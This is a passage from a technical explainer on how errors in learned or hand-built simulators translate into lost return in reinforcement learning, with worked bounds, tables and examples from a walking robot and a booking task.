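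The number of trials needed to learn such a simulator by counting grows with the inverse square of the error. In the earlier environment with 1,000 states, the number needed per state-action pair rises from 14 million to more than 5 billion.

Longer horizons require proportionally more accuracy. To limit the loss to 5% of the maximum, ε_P has to be about 0.0028 when the effective horizon is 10 steps, 0.00026 when it is 100, and 0.000026 when it is 1,000.

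Finding the exact best policy requires an even more accurate simulator. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, give a condition under which the policy that is optimal in the simulator is also optimal in reality. In every state, the best action has to beat every other action by about 2β/(1 − γ)², where β is the larger of the L1 transition error and the reward error. With ε_P = 0.005, β is 0.01 and the required lead is 200 points, twice the maximum return. With ε_P = 0.00026, the lead still has to be about 10 points. The lead is the return lost by taking the second-best action once and then continuing optimally, and a walking robot rarely loses 10 points from one slightly wrong motor command.

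A simulator that fails this test can still reduce the number of real trials needed. Feng and colleagues use its values to discard actions that fall too far below the best to be optimal in reality, then learn from real experience which remaining action to take. The reduction depends on how many actions remain. If all actions have the same value in the simulator, the number of real trials needed is of the same order of magnitude as without a simulator.

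### One reward per step or one at the end

In Example B only the final grade counts, so the gap depends only on how far the simulated and real runs have drifted apart by the end. There are 49 transitions before the last action, and the pass rate can be wrong by at most

1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_P)⁴⁹

If the grader also looks at the tool's reply to the last action, the exponent is 50. With ε_P = 0.01 and a perfect grader, the result is 0.39 with either exponent, compared with 0.49 from the additive rule. A true pass rate of 40% could therefore appear as high as 79% in the simulator. To guarantee a policy loss of at most 5 percentage points, ε_P must be at most about 0.0005, roughly double the limit in Example A, because this task is about half as long.

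Some papers describe the loss from simulator error as growing with the horizon, and others as growing with its square. The difference comes mostly from the scale of the rewards. With ε_P = 0.0001, doubling the effective horizon in Example A from 100 to 200 steps raises the bound from 0.98 to 3.9 points, a factor of four. Doubling the horizon in Example B from 50 to 100 steps raises the bound from 0.49 to 0.99 percentage points, a factor of two. The maximum return also doubles in Example A but stays at 1 in Example B, so both bounds double as a share of the maximum.

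The quadratic growth also holds only while the errors are small. With ε_P = 0.005, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps in Example A raises the bound from 33.1 to 99.7, a factor of three rather than four, because the bound is approaching the maximum and can't grow faster than it.

The timing of the reward matters too. For a task of H steps that can pay up to 1 at every step, Lobel and Parr's bound is

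H − (1 − ε_R) × (1 − (1 − ε_P)ᴴ)/ε_P

With 50 steps and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 10.5 out of a possible 50, or 21%. Example B, with the same length and error, has a bound of 39% because its single score comes at the end, when the drift is greatest. Rewards spread over the run include the early steps, when the simulator still mostly matches reality.

### When errors are distances

The overlap argument is useless for most physics engines. Even if a joint angle is always wrong by only 0.01 degrees, the simulator's predictions don't overlap with reality at all, and the bound in Example A is then 99. Such an error may not matter if it stays small, so the designer needs to know how it grows.

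*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) addresses this with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's example, the real state jumps up or down at random by c₁, and the simulated state by c₂. If c₁ and c₂ differ at all, the TV distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

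Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein error. The effect of this error after many steps depends on how the dynamics change the distance between nearby states. Suppose that when the same action is taken in two states, the next states are at most L times as far apart. L is then the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, whereas the previous section used the term for the value function.

If the simulated and real states are a distance e apart, the next step stretches that distance to at most L × e and adds a new error of at most Δ. Starting from zero, the error after n steps is at most

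Δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The following table shows the result for Δ = 0.01, in whatever unit measures the state.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total error levels off at Δ/(1 − L). When L is 1, the total grows by Δ per step, and when L is above 1, it grows geometrically. The totals differ little after ten steps, so a designer can't tell from a short test which case applies.

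Asadi and colleagues show that the error reaches the bound when the dynamics are linear and the simulator adds the same offset Δ at every step. Errors that change direction partly cancel. With L = 1 and independent, mean-zero per-step errors of typical size 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for a constant offset of 0.01.

L can be the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics or of the simulated ones, whichever is smaller. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real dynamics, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the learned ones. The one-step error has to be small at the states the simulated run visits if L comes from the real dynamics, and at the states the real run visits if L comes from the simulator. For a designer with recordings from the real robot, the simulator's constant is usually more practical,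 because they can compute it from the simulator and measure the error on the recordings.

The problem remains even with a very smooth simulator. If small differences between states grow by 10% per step in the real system but shrink in the simulator, the two must disagree more as the states move apart, so Δ can't be small everywhere.

### From distance to return

To turn distance into lost return, Asadi and colleagues assume that the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. The reward error at each step is then at most K times the distance error. Adding up the discounted steps gives

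|V_sim − V| ≤ γ K Δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

which holds only if L is below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1.01, the same growth of 1% per step that *On Training in Imagination* allows. Above it, the errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

The limit matters less if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the reward error in any step is then at most 1. Capping the error at 1 in every step gives a finite bound for any L. The next table uses Example A's discount factor with Δ = 0.01 and K = 0.1.

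| L | Formula's bound on the gap | Bound with each step capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.01 | 990 (vacuous) | 23.6 |
| 1.1 | none | 67.9 |

The row for L = 1 matches the 9.9 that the previous section got by assuming the value function changes by at most 10 points per degree. Asadi and colleagues prove that the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most K/(1 − γL), which is 10 here. They suggest that a designer may find it easier to check the smoothness of the dynamics than that of the value function.

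The multi-step result assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but most policies react to the state. For those policies, L has to include the reaction, which can change the error greatly. For example, if a system's state grows by 10% per step plus whatever the action adds, and the simulator is off by 0.01 each step, the error under a fixed sequence of actions is 11.6 after 50 steps. If the policy instead always subtracts 0.3 times the current state, differences between the simulated and real states shrink by 20% per step, and the error never exceeds 0.05. A policy that overreacts to small differences makes them grow.

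### Error growth in learned simulators

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether limiting a simulator's Lipschitz constant helps. They trained neural networks to simulate two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. To limit the Lipschitz constant, they restricted the size of the networks' weights to different degrees. They then trained policies in each simulator with the true reward function and tested them on the actual task. Policies performed best with an intermediate limit. This fits the theory, since a very tight limit stops the network from fitting the real dynamics, and a loose one lets errors grow.

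In more recent simulators, the growth of the error depends heavily on the network and the actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compared learned simulators with and without layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size. The errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without it, but not with it, when the predicted states kept a stable size. Without layer normalisation, simulators trained on random behaviour stayed accurate under random actions, but their errors exploded under the actions of better policies. A rollout test with one policy's actions is therefore a poor guide to the error under another's, which matters because training in a simulator changes the policy.

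*SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned simulator for quadrotor drones, measures the error that each step adds separately from the error already present. Around the 30th step, a baseline simulator's error in the drone's pose grew by about 0.14 per step, and SkyJEPA's by about 0.06. The study also compared normal rollouts with predictions that start from the true state at every step. The rollouts were sometimes more accurate over short horizons, which is another reason not to judge a simulator by a short test. Keeping rollouts short limits error growth but has a drawback that depends on how the designer trains the policy.

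Distance is a good measure of simulator error only if nearby states are worth about the same. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random environments with ten states each, paired each with a random simulator, and compared the simulator's error with the resulting error in value. When the reward was the number of the state, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error tracked the value error closely. When the rewards were random, the Wasserstein error had no advantage over TV distance. Example B is closer to the random case, because a payment card number with one wrong digit is very close to the right one but still makes the booking fail.

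The assumption also fails in physical systems. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid with walls where two agents starting in neighbouring cells can end up twice as far apart after one move, because a wall blocks only one of them. That makes L = 2, and 50 steps at that rate multiply an error by about 10¹⁵. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) found that the value of an action isn't a Lipschitz function of the state in many typical tasks, and proposed a coarser notion of smoothness that applies more widely. The same difficulty arises for a walking robot when a small difference in state decides whether its foot clears a step or catches it.

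## Checking whether the task is easier than the worst case

No guarantee based on ε_P alone can beat Lobel and Parr's bound, because some tasks reach it. Most tasks are probably easier than these worst cases, and a designer who can show that theirs is may get a much smaller bound. For example, the bound can be smaller when the dynamics are stable, with a Lipschitz constant below 1, because old errors then fade. Other results cover returns that vary little between runs, smooth control problems and errors that cancel, but each depends on conditions that a simulator may not meet.

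### Returns that vary little

Two simulators with the same TV error, 0.005, can take very different amounts of data to tell apart from reality. Suppose a transition always succeeds in reality but succeeds only 99.5% of the time in the simulator. The simulator gives 1,000 successes in a row a probability of 0.7%, so a designer with 1,000 recordings can reject it. If the transition really succeeds 50% of the time and the simulator's rate is 50.5%, the designer needs tens of thousands of recordings to notice.

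The squared Hellinger distance captures this difference. For two distributions p and q it is

h² = ½ × Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

The Hellinger distance h between distributions p and q lies between 0 and 1, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/h² samples. Here h² is 0.0025 for the transition that always succeeds, which means roughly 400 samples, and 0.0000125 for the one that succeeds 50% of the time, which means roughly 80,000.

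Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, give a lemma that relates this distance to averages. If a quantity between 0 and 1 follows p in reality and q in the simulator, its two averages differ by at most

6σh + 8h²

where σ is its standard deviation under p. An earlier version, in *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024), uses a divergence that equals h² up to a constant factor. With h = 0.01, the lemma allows a difference of 0.031 if σ is 0.5, but only 0.0008 if σ is 0. A bound that ignores variance, √2 × h, gives 0.014, so the lemma helps here only when σ is below about 0.22.

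Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, use the lemma to remove the horizon from a bound on policy loss. They fit a simulator to K recorded runs of H steps by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. Suppose there are M candidate models and the designer accepts a probability δ that the bound fails. The fitted simulator's h², summed over all recorded transitions, is then at most a constant times B = log(M/δ). This limit doesn't depend on H, so the average sum per run is at most a constant times B/K.

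The exact equation for the gap adds up each step's error in the expected value of the next state. If we bound each error by a multiple of h, the sum can reach about √(H × B/K), which grows with the horizon. The lemma replaces h with σh + h², leaving out constants, where σ is now the standard deviation of the next state's value. The squares of these σ's add up to at most the variance of the return, which can't exceed ¼ if the return lies between 0 and 1, however long the run is. The sum becomes about √(Var × B/K) + B/K, which doesn't contain H. The full proof also has to convert variances of simulated values into variances of real ones.

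For policies trained on a fixed set of recordings, the resulting bound on policy loss is a constant times

√(C × Var × B/K) + C × B/K

where Var is the variance of the best policy's return and C measures how well the recordings cover the states that the best policy visits. Take a million candidate models, δ = 0.05, C = 2 and 10,000 runs of Example B, and suppose the unstated constant is 1. The bound is then 3.2 percentage points if the best policy passes half the time and 0.9 points if it passes 99% of the time. If the best policy's return doesn't vary at all, the loss shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K, so halving it takes twice as many runs rather than four times as many.

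### When the low-variance bound applies

The bound assumes that the total reward in a run is at most 1. Example B satisfies this. In Example A the designer can satisfy it by dividing every reward by 100, but the bound on the loss in the original units is then 100 times larger. The horizon therefore drops out only when the loss is measured as a share of the maximum total reward.

The dynamics must also stay the same throughout the run. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that if the dynamics can differ at every step, the number of things to learn grows with H, and a dependence like √H is unavoidable in general. A robot whose simulator leaves out the battery has this problem, because the same command in the same recorded state produces less force late in the run.

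The most demanding condition is that one of the candidate models must be exactly right. A physics engine with perfectly rigid links can't satisfy it, whatever values the designer chooses for mass and friction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much error can result when this condition fails, though it studies imitation learning and next-token sequence models rather than simulators. When the true process is among the candidates, the error in whole sequences doesn't depend on their length. Otherwise, in some cases, training picks a candidate whose squared Hellinger distance from the truth is of the order of ε²H, where H is the sequence length, even though another candidate's is at most ε². With ε² = 0.001 and 500 steps, the chosen model's distance is of the order of 0.5, while the better candidate's is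 at most 0.001.

In principle the data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the estimator that does so requires an impractical optimisation. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each step can avoid a factor of order H. Language-model simulators also learn by next-token prediction, so the problem probably affects them.

The theorem also requires the planning method to be optimistic or pessimistic. Wang, Zhou and colleagues keep every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. With fixed recordings, they choose the policy whose worst return across those models is highest. Fitting one simulator and training a policy in it does not meet this requirement. Wang, Kallus and Sun note that this kind of optimisation is NP-hard for tasks with several steps, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues say that their algorithms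 are not computationally tractable.

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound may require an unrealistic amount of data to be useful. Zhou and colleagues' bound for small discrete tasks doesn't depend on the horizon at all. It limits the total loss over K runs to √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the second term is 6.4 billion. Since no run can lose more than 1, the bound is vacuous until the agent has completed billions of runs.

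None of these results helps a designer whose simulator is fixed and structurally wrong. The bounds limit the loss in terms of the amount of data, and they work because a little data from a nearly deterministic task is enough to rule out wrong candidate models. Low variance doesn't make the remaining errors less harmful. In Lobel and Parr's example, the real robot never falls, so its return has zero variance, yet the gap is the largest possible for the simulator's one-step error. Recording more runs would help only if the designer used them to refit the simulator.

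### Smooth control problems

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analyse what happens when a designer estimates the linear function and uses the best controller for that estimate on the real system. For small enough ε, an estimation error of ε leads to a policy loss on the order of ε².

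A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the real system be x′ = x + u + noise, where x is the state, u is the action and the noise has variance 1. The cost is the long-run average of x² + u². The best controller is u = −0.618x, with a cost of 1.618. Suppose the simulator uses x′ = (1 + ε)x + u + noise, and the designer applies the simulator's best controller to the real system.

| ε | Cost in the simulator | Real cost | Evaluation gap | Policy loss |
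|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.693 | 1.623 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 0.135 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 1.952 | 1.702 | 0.250 | 0.084 |

Doubling ε roughly doubles the evaluation gap but quadruples the policy loss. The simulator's error shifts the controller's coefficient roughly in proportion to ε, from −0.618 to −0.703 when ε = 0.1. The real cost is lowest at −0.618, so the cost curve is flat there and a small shift raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift.

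The same reasoning works for any smooth problem with a single adjustable policy parameter. If the real value curves downwards with curvature c around its maximum, and the simulator gets the slope wrong by g, the chosen parameter is off by about g/c and the loss is about g²/(2c). An error that adds the same amount to every policy's value doesn't affect the slope, so it causes no loss.

This simulator is poor by the standards of the simulation lemma. With ε = 0.1 and x = 1, its TV error is about 0.04, nearly four times the level at which the lemma becomes vacuous for Example A. However, the real loss is 1.3% of the optimal cost.

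The requirement that ε be small enough is a serious restriction. If the real system is x′ = 1.7x + u + noise and the designer still uses the controller u = −0.618x, each step multiplies the state by 1.082, and the cost grows without limit. No single threshold for ε works for every system. Mania and colleagues give an example where the action has an effect of size ε in the real system and none in the simulator, so the designer can't compute a controller from that simulator, however small ε is.

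The proven threshold can also be far lower than the real one. For the system in the table, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.0009, although the quadratic pattern still holds at 0.2. They also compare their method with an earlier robust controller, which accounts for model uncertainty. The robust controller has a loss bound proportional to ε rather than ε², but it tolerates larger errors.

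If you estimate the system from N samples, ε shrinks like 1/√N, so the loss shrinks like 1/N. With little data, a controller computed from a single estimate can do badly. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) shows that a controller designed for a range of plausible systems performs better with little data and still reaches the 1/N rate.

*Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a controller that keeps updating its model while it runs, but builds the model from a fixed set of components that can't represent the real system exactly. Over T steps, the total extra cost includes a term proportional to T, because more data can't remove this structural error. The term is unavoidable unless the controller also updates the components. When the mismatch is small,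 though, the term becomes the largest only over long periods, and until then using the fixed components can work better than learning from scratch.

Some parts of Example A, such as small corrections to the walking speed, may behave like a smooth control problem. Others don't, because the outcome changes abruptly depending on whether the foot clears a step. The argument also holds only if the chosen policy changes gradually with the simulator. The robot with two gaits could only switch from one to the other, so its loss was proportional to ε_P. The same is true of most choices in Example B, such as which booking to cancel.

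### Errors that cancel

The worst-case bound ignores cancellation between positive and negative errors. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, analyze this cancellation in value learning, not in simulators. In value learning, a program learns to estimate the return that follows each action. The error at each step, called a residual, is the estimate for that step minus the sum of the reward and the next step's estimate. On a deterministic path with a known final value and no discounting, the error in the first estimate is the sum of the residuals.

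The typical size of the sum of the residuals grows like √H if they average zero and are only weakly correlated, but like H if they all have the same sign. For example, every residual is positive when all rewards are negative and the learning method pulls its estimates towards zero. With discounting, both kinds of growth level off at about the effective horizon.

The √H rule describes how residuals add up but doesn't predict their size. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, the horizon grew eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 steps. If the residuals had stayed the same size, the error of standard one-step learning would have grown 2.8-fold under the √H rule, or eightfold if they all had the same sign. It grew about a thousandfold, so the residuals must have become much larger.

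The same arithmetic applies to a simulator, because the evaluation gap is also a discounted sum of one-step errors. Suppose the simulator in Example A is wrong by about 0.1 points at each step. If all the errors have the same sign, the gap is 10 points. If they are independent with mean zero, it is typically about 0.7. A walking robot's gap is in between, because a fixed simulator makes the same error every time the robot returns to the same state. If the gait repeats every 20 steps, there are only 20 independent errors, and the typical gap is 2.2 points.

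Even this partial cancellation happens only if the policy's actions don't depend on the simulator's errors. Training breaks that condition because it favours whatever the simulator overrates, as with the ten equal policies earlier. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions that all lead to the same next states, and the simulator's errors in their rewards are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The error on the chosen action then averages +0.154, so the simulated value is about 15 points too high, and this excess grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

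That example loses no real return because all ten actions are equally good. But suppose there are only two actions and one really earns 0.1 more than the other. With the same simulator errors, training picks the worse action in about 24% of states. This lowers the real return by 0.024 points per step, or 2.4 points over the effective horizon, and twice that if the horizon doubles. The losses can't cancel, because every wrong choice lowers the return. The designer could check the simulator against recordings of an older policy, find errors that average to zero, and still lose these 2.4 points.

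## Measuring simulator error where the policy will go

A designer usually has only recordings of an earlier policy to check a simulator against. The recordings leave out most state-action pairs, so the designer can't determine ε_P from them but can estimate the average error over the pairs they contain. An average can also support a guarantee, but only for policies that visit roughly the same pairs as the recordings, and a policy trained in the simulator often visits different ones.

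### Estimating one-step error from recordings

Even the average TV distance is hard to estimate. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer sees samples of the real next state but never its probabilities. When the state is continuous, states rarely repeat, so the data usually contain only one outcome for each state-action pair. Designers therefore use substitutes for the TV distance, each of which can mislead.

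For a deterministic simulator, you can measure error by counting wrong predictions, because the TV distance at a state-action pair equals the probability that the real next state differs from the predicted one. If the real robot falls 10% of the time it makes a certain movement and the simulator always keeps it upright, the TV distance is 0.10. Counting doesn't work for a random simulator, because even a perfect simulator of a coin toss disagrees with the real coin half the time. In Example B, a real tool reply containing a random ten-digit booking number would almost never match the simulated one, however good the simulator.

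Learned simulators usually come with a different score, based on the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to the next state that really occurred. The average of this logarithm, with its sign reversed, is the likelihood loss. Dann and colleagues split it into two parts. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and the simulated probability, and it is zero only for a perfect simulator. The entropy measures how random the environment is, and no simulator can reduce it. Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence into a bound on the TV distance:

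TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality applies only to the KL divergence, so the designer has to subtract the entropy from the likelihood loss first. For the robot that stays upright with probability 0.90 in reality and 0.95 in the simulator, the likelihood loss is 0.346, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.021 is KL divergence. The inequality then bounds the TV distance at 0.10, twice the true value of 0.05. If the designer forgets to subtract the entropy, the bound is 0.42, and even a perfect simulator would get 0.40. One of Dann and colleagues' theorems leaves the entropy in, which is valid but can make the bound useless. If every step in Example A were as random as this one, the theorem would bound the evaluation gap of a perfect simulator at about 3,990 points on a 100-point scale.

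The entropy cancels when a designer compares two simulators on the same recordings, so the likelihood loss can rank them by KL divergence. The loss is much less useful for guaranteeing a small TV distance. Ensuring that the distance is at most 0.005 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.00005, so the designer would have to know the entropy of 0.325 to about one part in 6,500. The loss also becomes infinite if the simulator gives zero probability to any real outcome, even if that outcome is very rare and the TV distance is tiny.

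Another method trains a second program, called a critic, to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The critic takes a state, an action and a next state, and outputs a score between −1 and 1 that should be high for real transitions. The average TV distance is half the largest difference that any such function can reach between the average scores of real and simulated transitions. This method needs only one real next state per state-action pair, and it doesn't require the entropy.

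Any particular critic reaches at most that largest difference, so it gives a lower estimate of the TV distance. A critic that can't look up customer records can't tell an invented payment card from a real one, so its estimate will be near 0 where the true TV distance is 1. Dann and colleagues add a term for this shortfall to their bound, but a designer can't observe its size. The estimate can also be too high if the designer computes it on the critic's training transitions, which the critic may have memorised.

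Detecting small errors takes many transitions. If half the transitions are real and half simulated, and the average TV distance is 0.005, the best possible critic sorts them correctly 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing this accuracy from guessing, at two standard errors, takes about 160,000 transitions.

Critics can help find where a simulator is wrong. Dann and colleagues trained a simulator of a flat space divided by a wall with a gap in its middle, and a strong wind blew in and around the gap. The first recordings came from random behaviour and hardly covered the gap. The critic gave its highest error scores to the wall and the windy gap, where the simulator was worst.

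### A bound from the average error

The simulation lemma replaces every error in the exact equation for the evaluation gap by the largest one. If we bound each error by the TV distance at its own pair instead, and assume that the rewards are right, we get

|V_sim(π) − V(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − γ) × (average ε_P under π's occupancy)

The middle factor is the largest possible value, which is 100 in Example A. The multiplier is therefore still 9,900, but it now applies to an average error. Errors in the simulator's rewards add another term, equal to the average reward error times the effective horizon.

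The average is over the policy's own occupancy in the real environment, while the recordings usually come from some other policy. To move from one to the other, let C be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between the policy's occupancy and the pair's share of the recordings. This is the coverage constant. The policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the recordings, so

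|V_sim(π) − V(π)| ≤ C × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average ε_P on the recordings)

C is 1 if the recordings come from the policy itself, and infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that the recordings don't contain.

Dann and colleagues prove this step for a general measure of one-step error and then apply it to the TV distance as estimated by a critic. Their bound is

γ/(1 − γ) × κ × ½ × (critic's score difference + critic's shortfall)

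where κ is their coverage constant. The formula seems to have one horizon factor fewer than ours. The missing factor is inside κ, because their occupancy sums to the effective horizon instead of 1. They require the occupancy of every policy to be at most κ times the data's share at each pair. Summing both sides over all pairs gives κ ≥ 1/(1 − γ), and in general κ = C/(1 − γ). In Example A, κ is therefore at least 100 even when the recordings match the policy perfectly. A designer who read perfect coverage as κ = 1 would compute a bound 100 times too small.

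Some bounds use no coverage constant and instead limit how far the policy's actions may differ from those of the policy that made the recordings. In the survey by Luo and colleagues, the gap is at most

√2 × γ/(1 − γ)² × √ε_m + 2√2/(1 − γ)² × √ε_π

where ε_m is the simulator's average KL divergence on the recordings and ε_π is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action choices in any state. Both terms carry the squared horizon. In Example A, the second term alone reaches 100 when ε_π is 0.0000125. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small means that the two policies choose differently at most once in 400 decisions. The bound is thus vacuous for any policy that differs noticeably from the old one, even if the simulator is perfect.

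The 2018 framework by Luo and colleagues has a similar term. Their bound averages the error over the states of a fixed reference policy, because using each candidate policy's own states would require new real runs for every candidate. The bound holds only for policies close to the reference policy.

### When the policy leaves the recordings

Suppose the robot in Example A is either walking or stumbling. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.1 per step in reality and 0.6 in the simulator, so ε_P is 0.5 while it stumbles. The simulator is exact while the robot walks. The designer recorded a careful gait, which earns 0.8 per step and leads to a stumble about once in 9,000 steps. Stumbling earns nothing and makes up 0.1% of the recordings, so 10,000 recorded steps include about ten steps of stumbling, or roughly one stumble.

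The average ε_P on the recordings is 0.0005. For the careful gait, this gives a bound of 9,900 × 0.0005 = 4.95 points out of 100, whereas the ordinary lemma would give 4,950. The designer then trains a policy in the simulator, and the policy learns a lunging gait. That gait earns 1 per step while the robot walks, but the robot starts to stumble on 4.7% of steps.

| | Careful gait | Lunging gait |
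|---|---|---|
| Share of real time spent stumbling | 0.1% | 30% |
| Average ε_P under the gait's real occupancy | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| Bound on the evaluation gap | 4.95 | 1,485 (vacuous) |
| Value in the simulator | 80.0 | 92.8 |
| Value in reality | 79.9 | 70.0 |

Stumbles are 300 times as frequent with the lunging gait as in the recordings, so C is 300. The bound is already vacuous for a gait that stumbles 2% of the time. Training selected the lunging gait because its simulated value is almost 13 points higher than the careful gait's, but its real return is about 10 points lower.

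The true gap of the lunging gait is 22.8, far below the bound of 1,485. As with the falling robot, a wrong transition reduces the return by less than the 100 points that the bound assumes, because in this simulator being upright is worth only 1.54 points more than stumbling. Replacing the 100 with 1.54 lowers the bound to 22.8, exactly the gap. The designer can get the 1.54 from the simulator, so this improvement requires no real trials. It helps much less when a wrong transition leads to something permanent, such as a fall.

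The designer could also have noticed the problem before running the lunging gait on the real robot. The average-case bound also holds with the simulated occupancy in place of the real one, and the simulated robot stumbles 7.2% of the time, 72 times as often as in the recordings. Such ratios are hard to estimate in a large state space, but the designer can at least measure how far the simulated states are from the recorded ones.

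Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, did this for a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt a published simulator design and trained it on the 10,000 recorded steps its developers had released. Policies trained in the rebuilt simulators were then tested in a hand-built physics model that stood in for reality. Three rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, but the policies trained in them fell in every test episode. A policy trained in the developers' own simulator fell in only 10% of episodes, although its simulated return was lower.

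The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the developers' walking policy. For the policy trained in the developers' simulator, the ratio was 1.9. None of the 10,000 recorded steps was a fall, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall.

### Why training finds the errors

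Training in a simulator steers a policy away from regions where the simulator is too pessimistic, so errors there no longer affect the policy's score. It also steers the policy towards regions where the simulator is too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell therefore expect their worst case to occur in practice, since a simulator with little data about a region can badly overestimate the return from going there.

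This selection effect resembles overfitting, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) studies a related problem, that a decision looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. Testing on held-out data usually protects against overfitting, but it doesn't help here because the held-out recordings come from the same old policy as the rest. In the stumbling example, a million more steps of the careful gait would still give an average error of 0.0005 for the same simulator. The designer needs a bound that holds for every policy training could choose, so C has to be the largest coverage constant among them.

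*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a simulator is nearly always exploitable, meaning that there are two policies it ranks in the opposite order to reality. The proof uses a continuous range of policies, such as all the ways of mixing the available actions. If every small policy change that raises the simulated value also raises the real value, the two rankings agree throughout. Otherwise, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the simulator wrongly ranks the policies before and after it. The only exceptions are simulators that rank all policies as reality does, and cases where all policies have the same value in reality or in the simulator. The result still holds if the policies are restricted to nearly optimal ones.

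The theorem doesn't imply that the wrong rankings are large. The same paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to limit their size. In Example A with ε_P = 0.005 everywhere, if one policy scores more than 33.1 points higher in the simulator, the other can't score more than 33.1 points higher in reality. Of the two gaits above, the one that scores about 13 points higher in the simulator scores about 10 points lower in reality. The limit holds only if the error is small everywhere.

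Singh's study also shows that a simulator chosen for its low error on recordings can still produce a policy that fails. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' simulator and trained each one a little further on data from the physics model. On held-out episodes of the developers' walking policy, all 18 copies predicted better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk, including the three with the lowest one-step error.

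This evidence comes from one robot and one family of closely related simulators, and Singh deliberately tested copies near the point where policies stopped walking. Singh's main pre-planned comparisons of accuracy checks were inconclusive. Still, the results show that a simulator can become more accurate on a good policy's path while becoming less useful for training a new policy. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends training policies against a simulator partly to expose errors that checks on recordings miss.

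### Recordings that cover many policies

A designer who knows the candidate policies in advance can record data from all of them. With 20 candidate gaits, recording each for the same length of time guarantees that C is at most 20 for every gait, since each gait's own states make up a twentieth of the data. Because C could be 20, the simulator's average ε_P on the recordings must be at most about 0.00005 to bound the gap at 10 points in Example A.

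*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines coverability as the smallest coverage constant that any choice of data could achieve for a whole set of policies. It equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the largest share of time that any policy in the set can spend in each pair. For twenty gaits, coverability is 20 if they visit entirely separate states and close to 1 if they mostly overlap. As *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the coverage constant of any actual data set is at least this large. To collect the ideal data, the designer would have to know where every policy goes in reality.

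Without that knowledge, Ross and Bagnell argue, the safest choice is often to sample all state-action pairs equally. The coverage constant can then be as large as the number of pairs, which is 10,000 in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. At that value, a 10-point bound would require an average ε_P of about one in ten million. Equal sampling also requires putting the real system into any state, which is impossible for most robots.

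### Collecting new data with the current policy

Ross and Bagnell's alternative is to collect data where the trained policy actually goes. Their method, based on an earlier algorithm called DAgger, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Collect real transitions, half by running that policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as a human expert's demonstrations.
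3. Refit the simulator to all the data collected so far, and start again.

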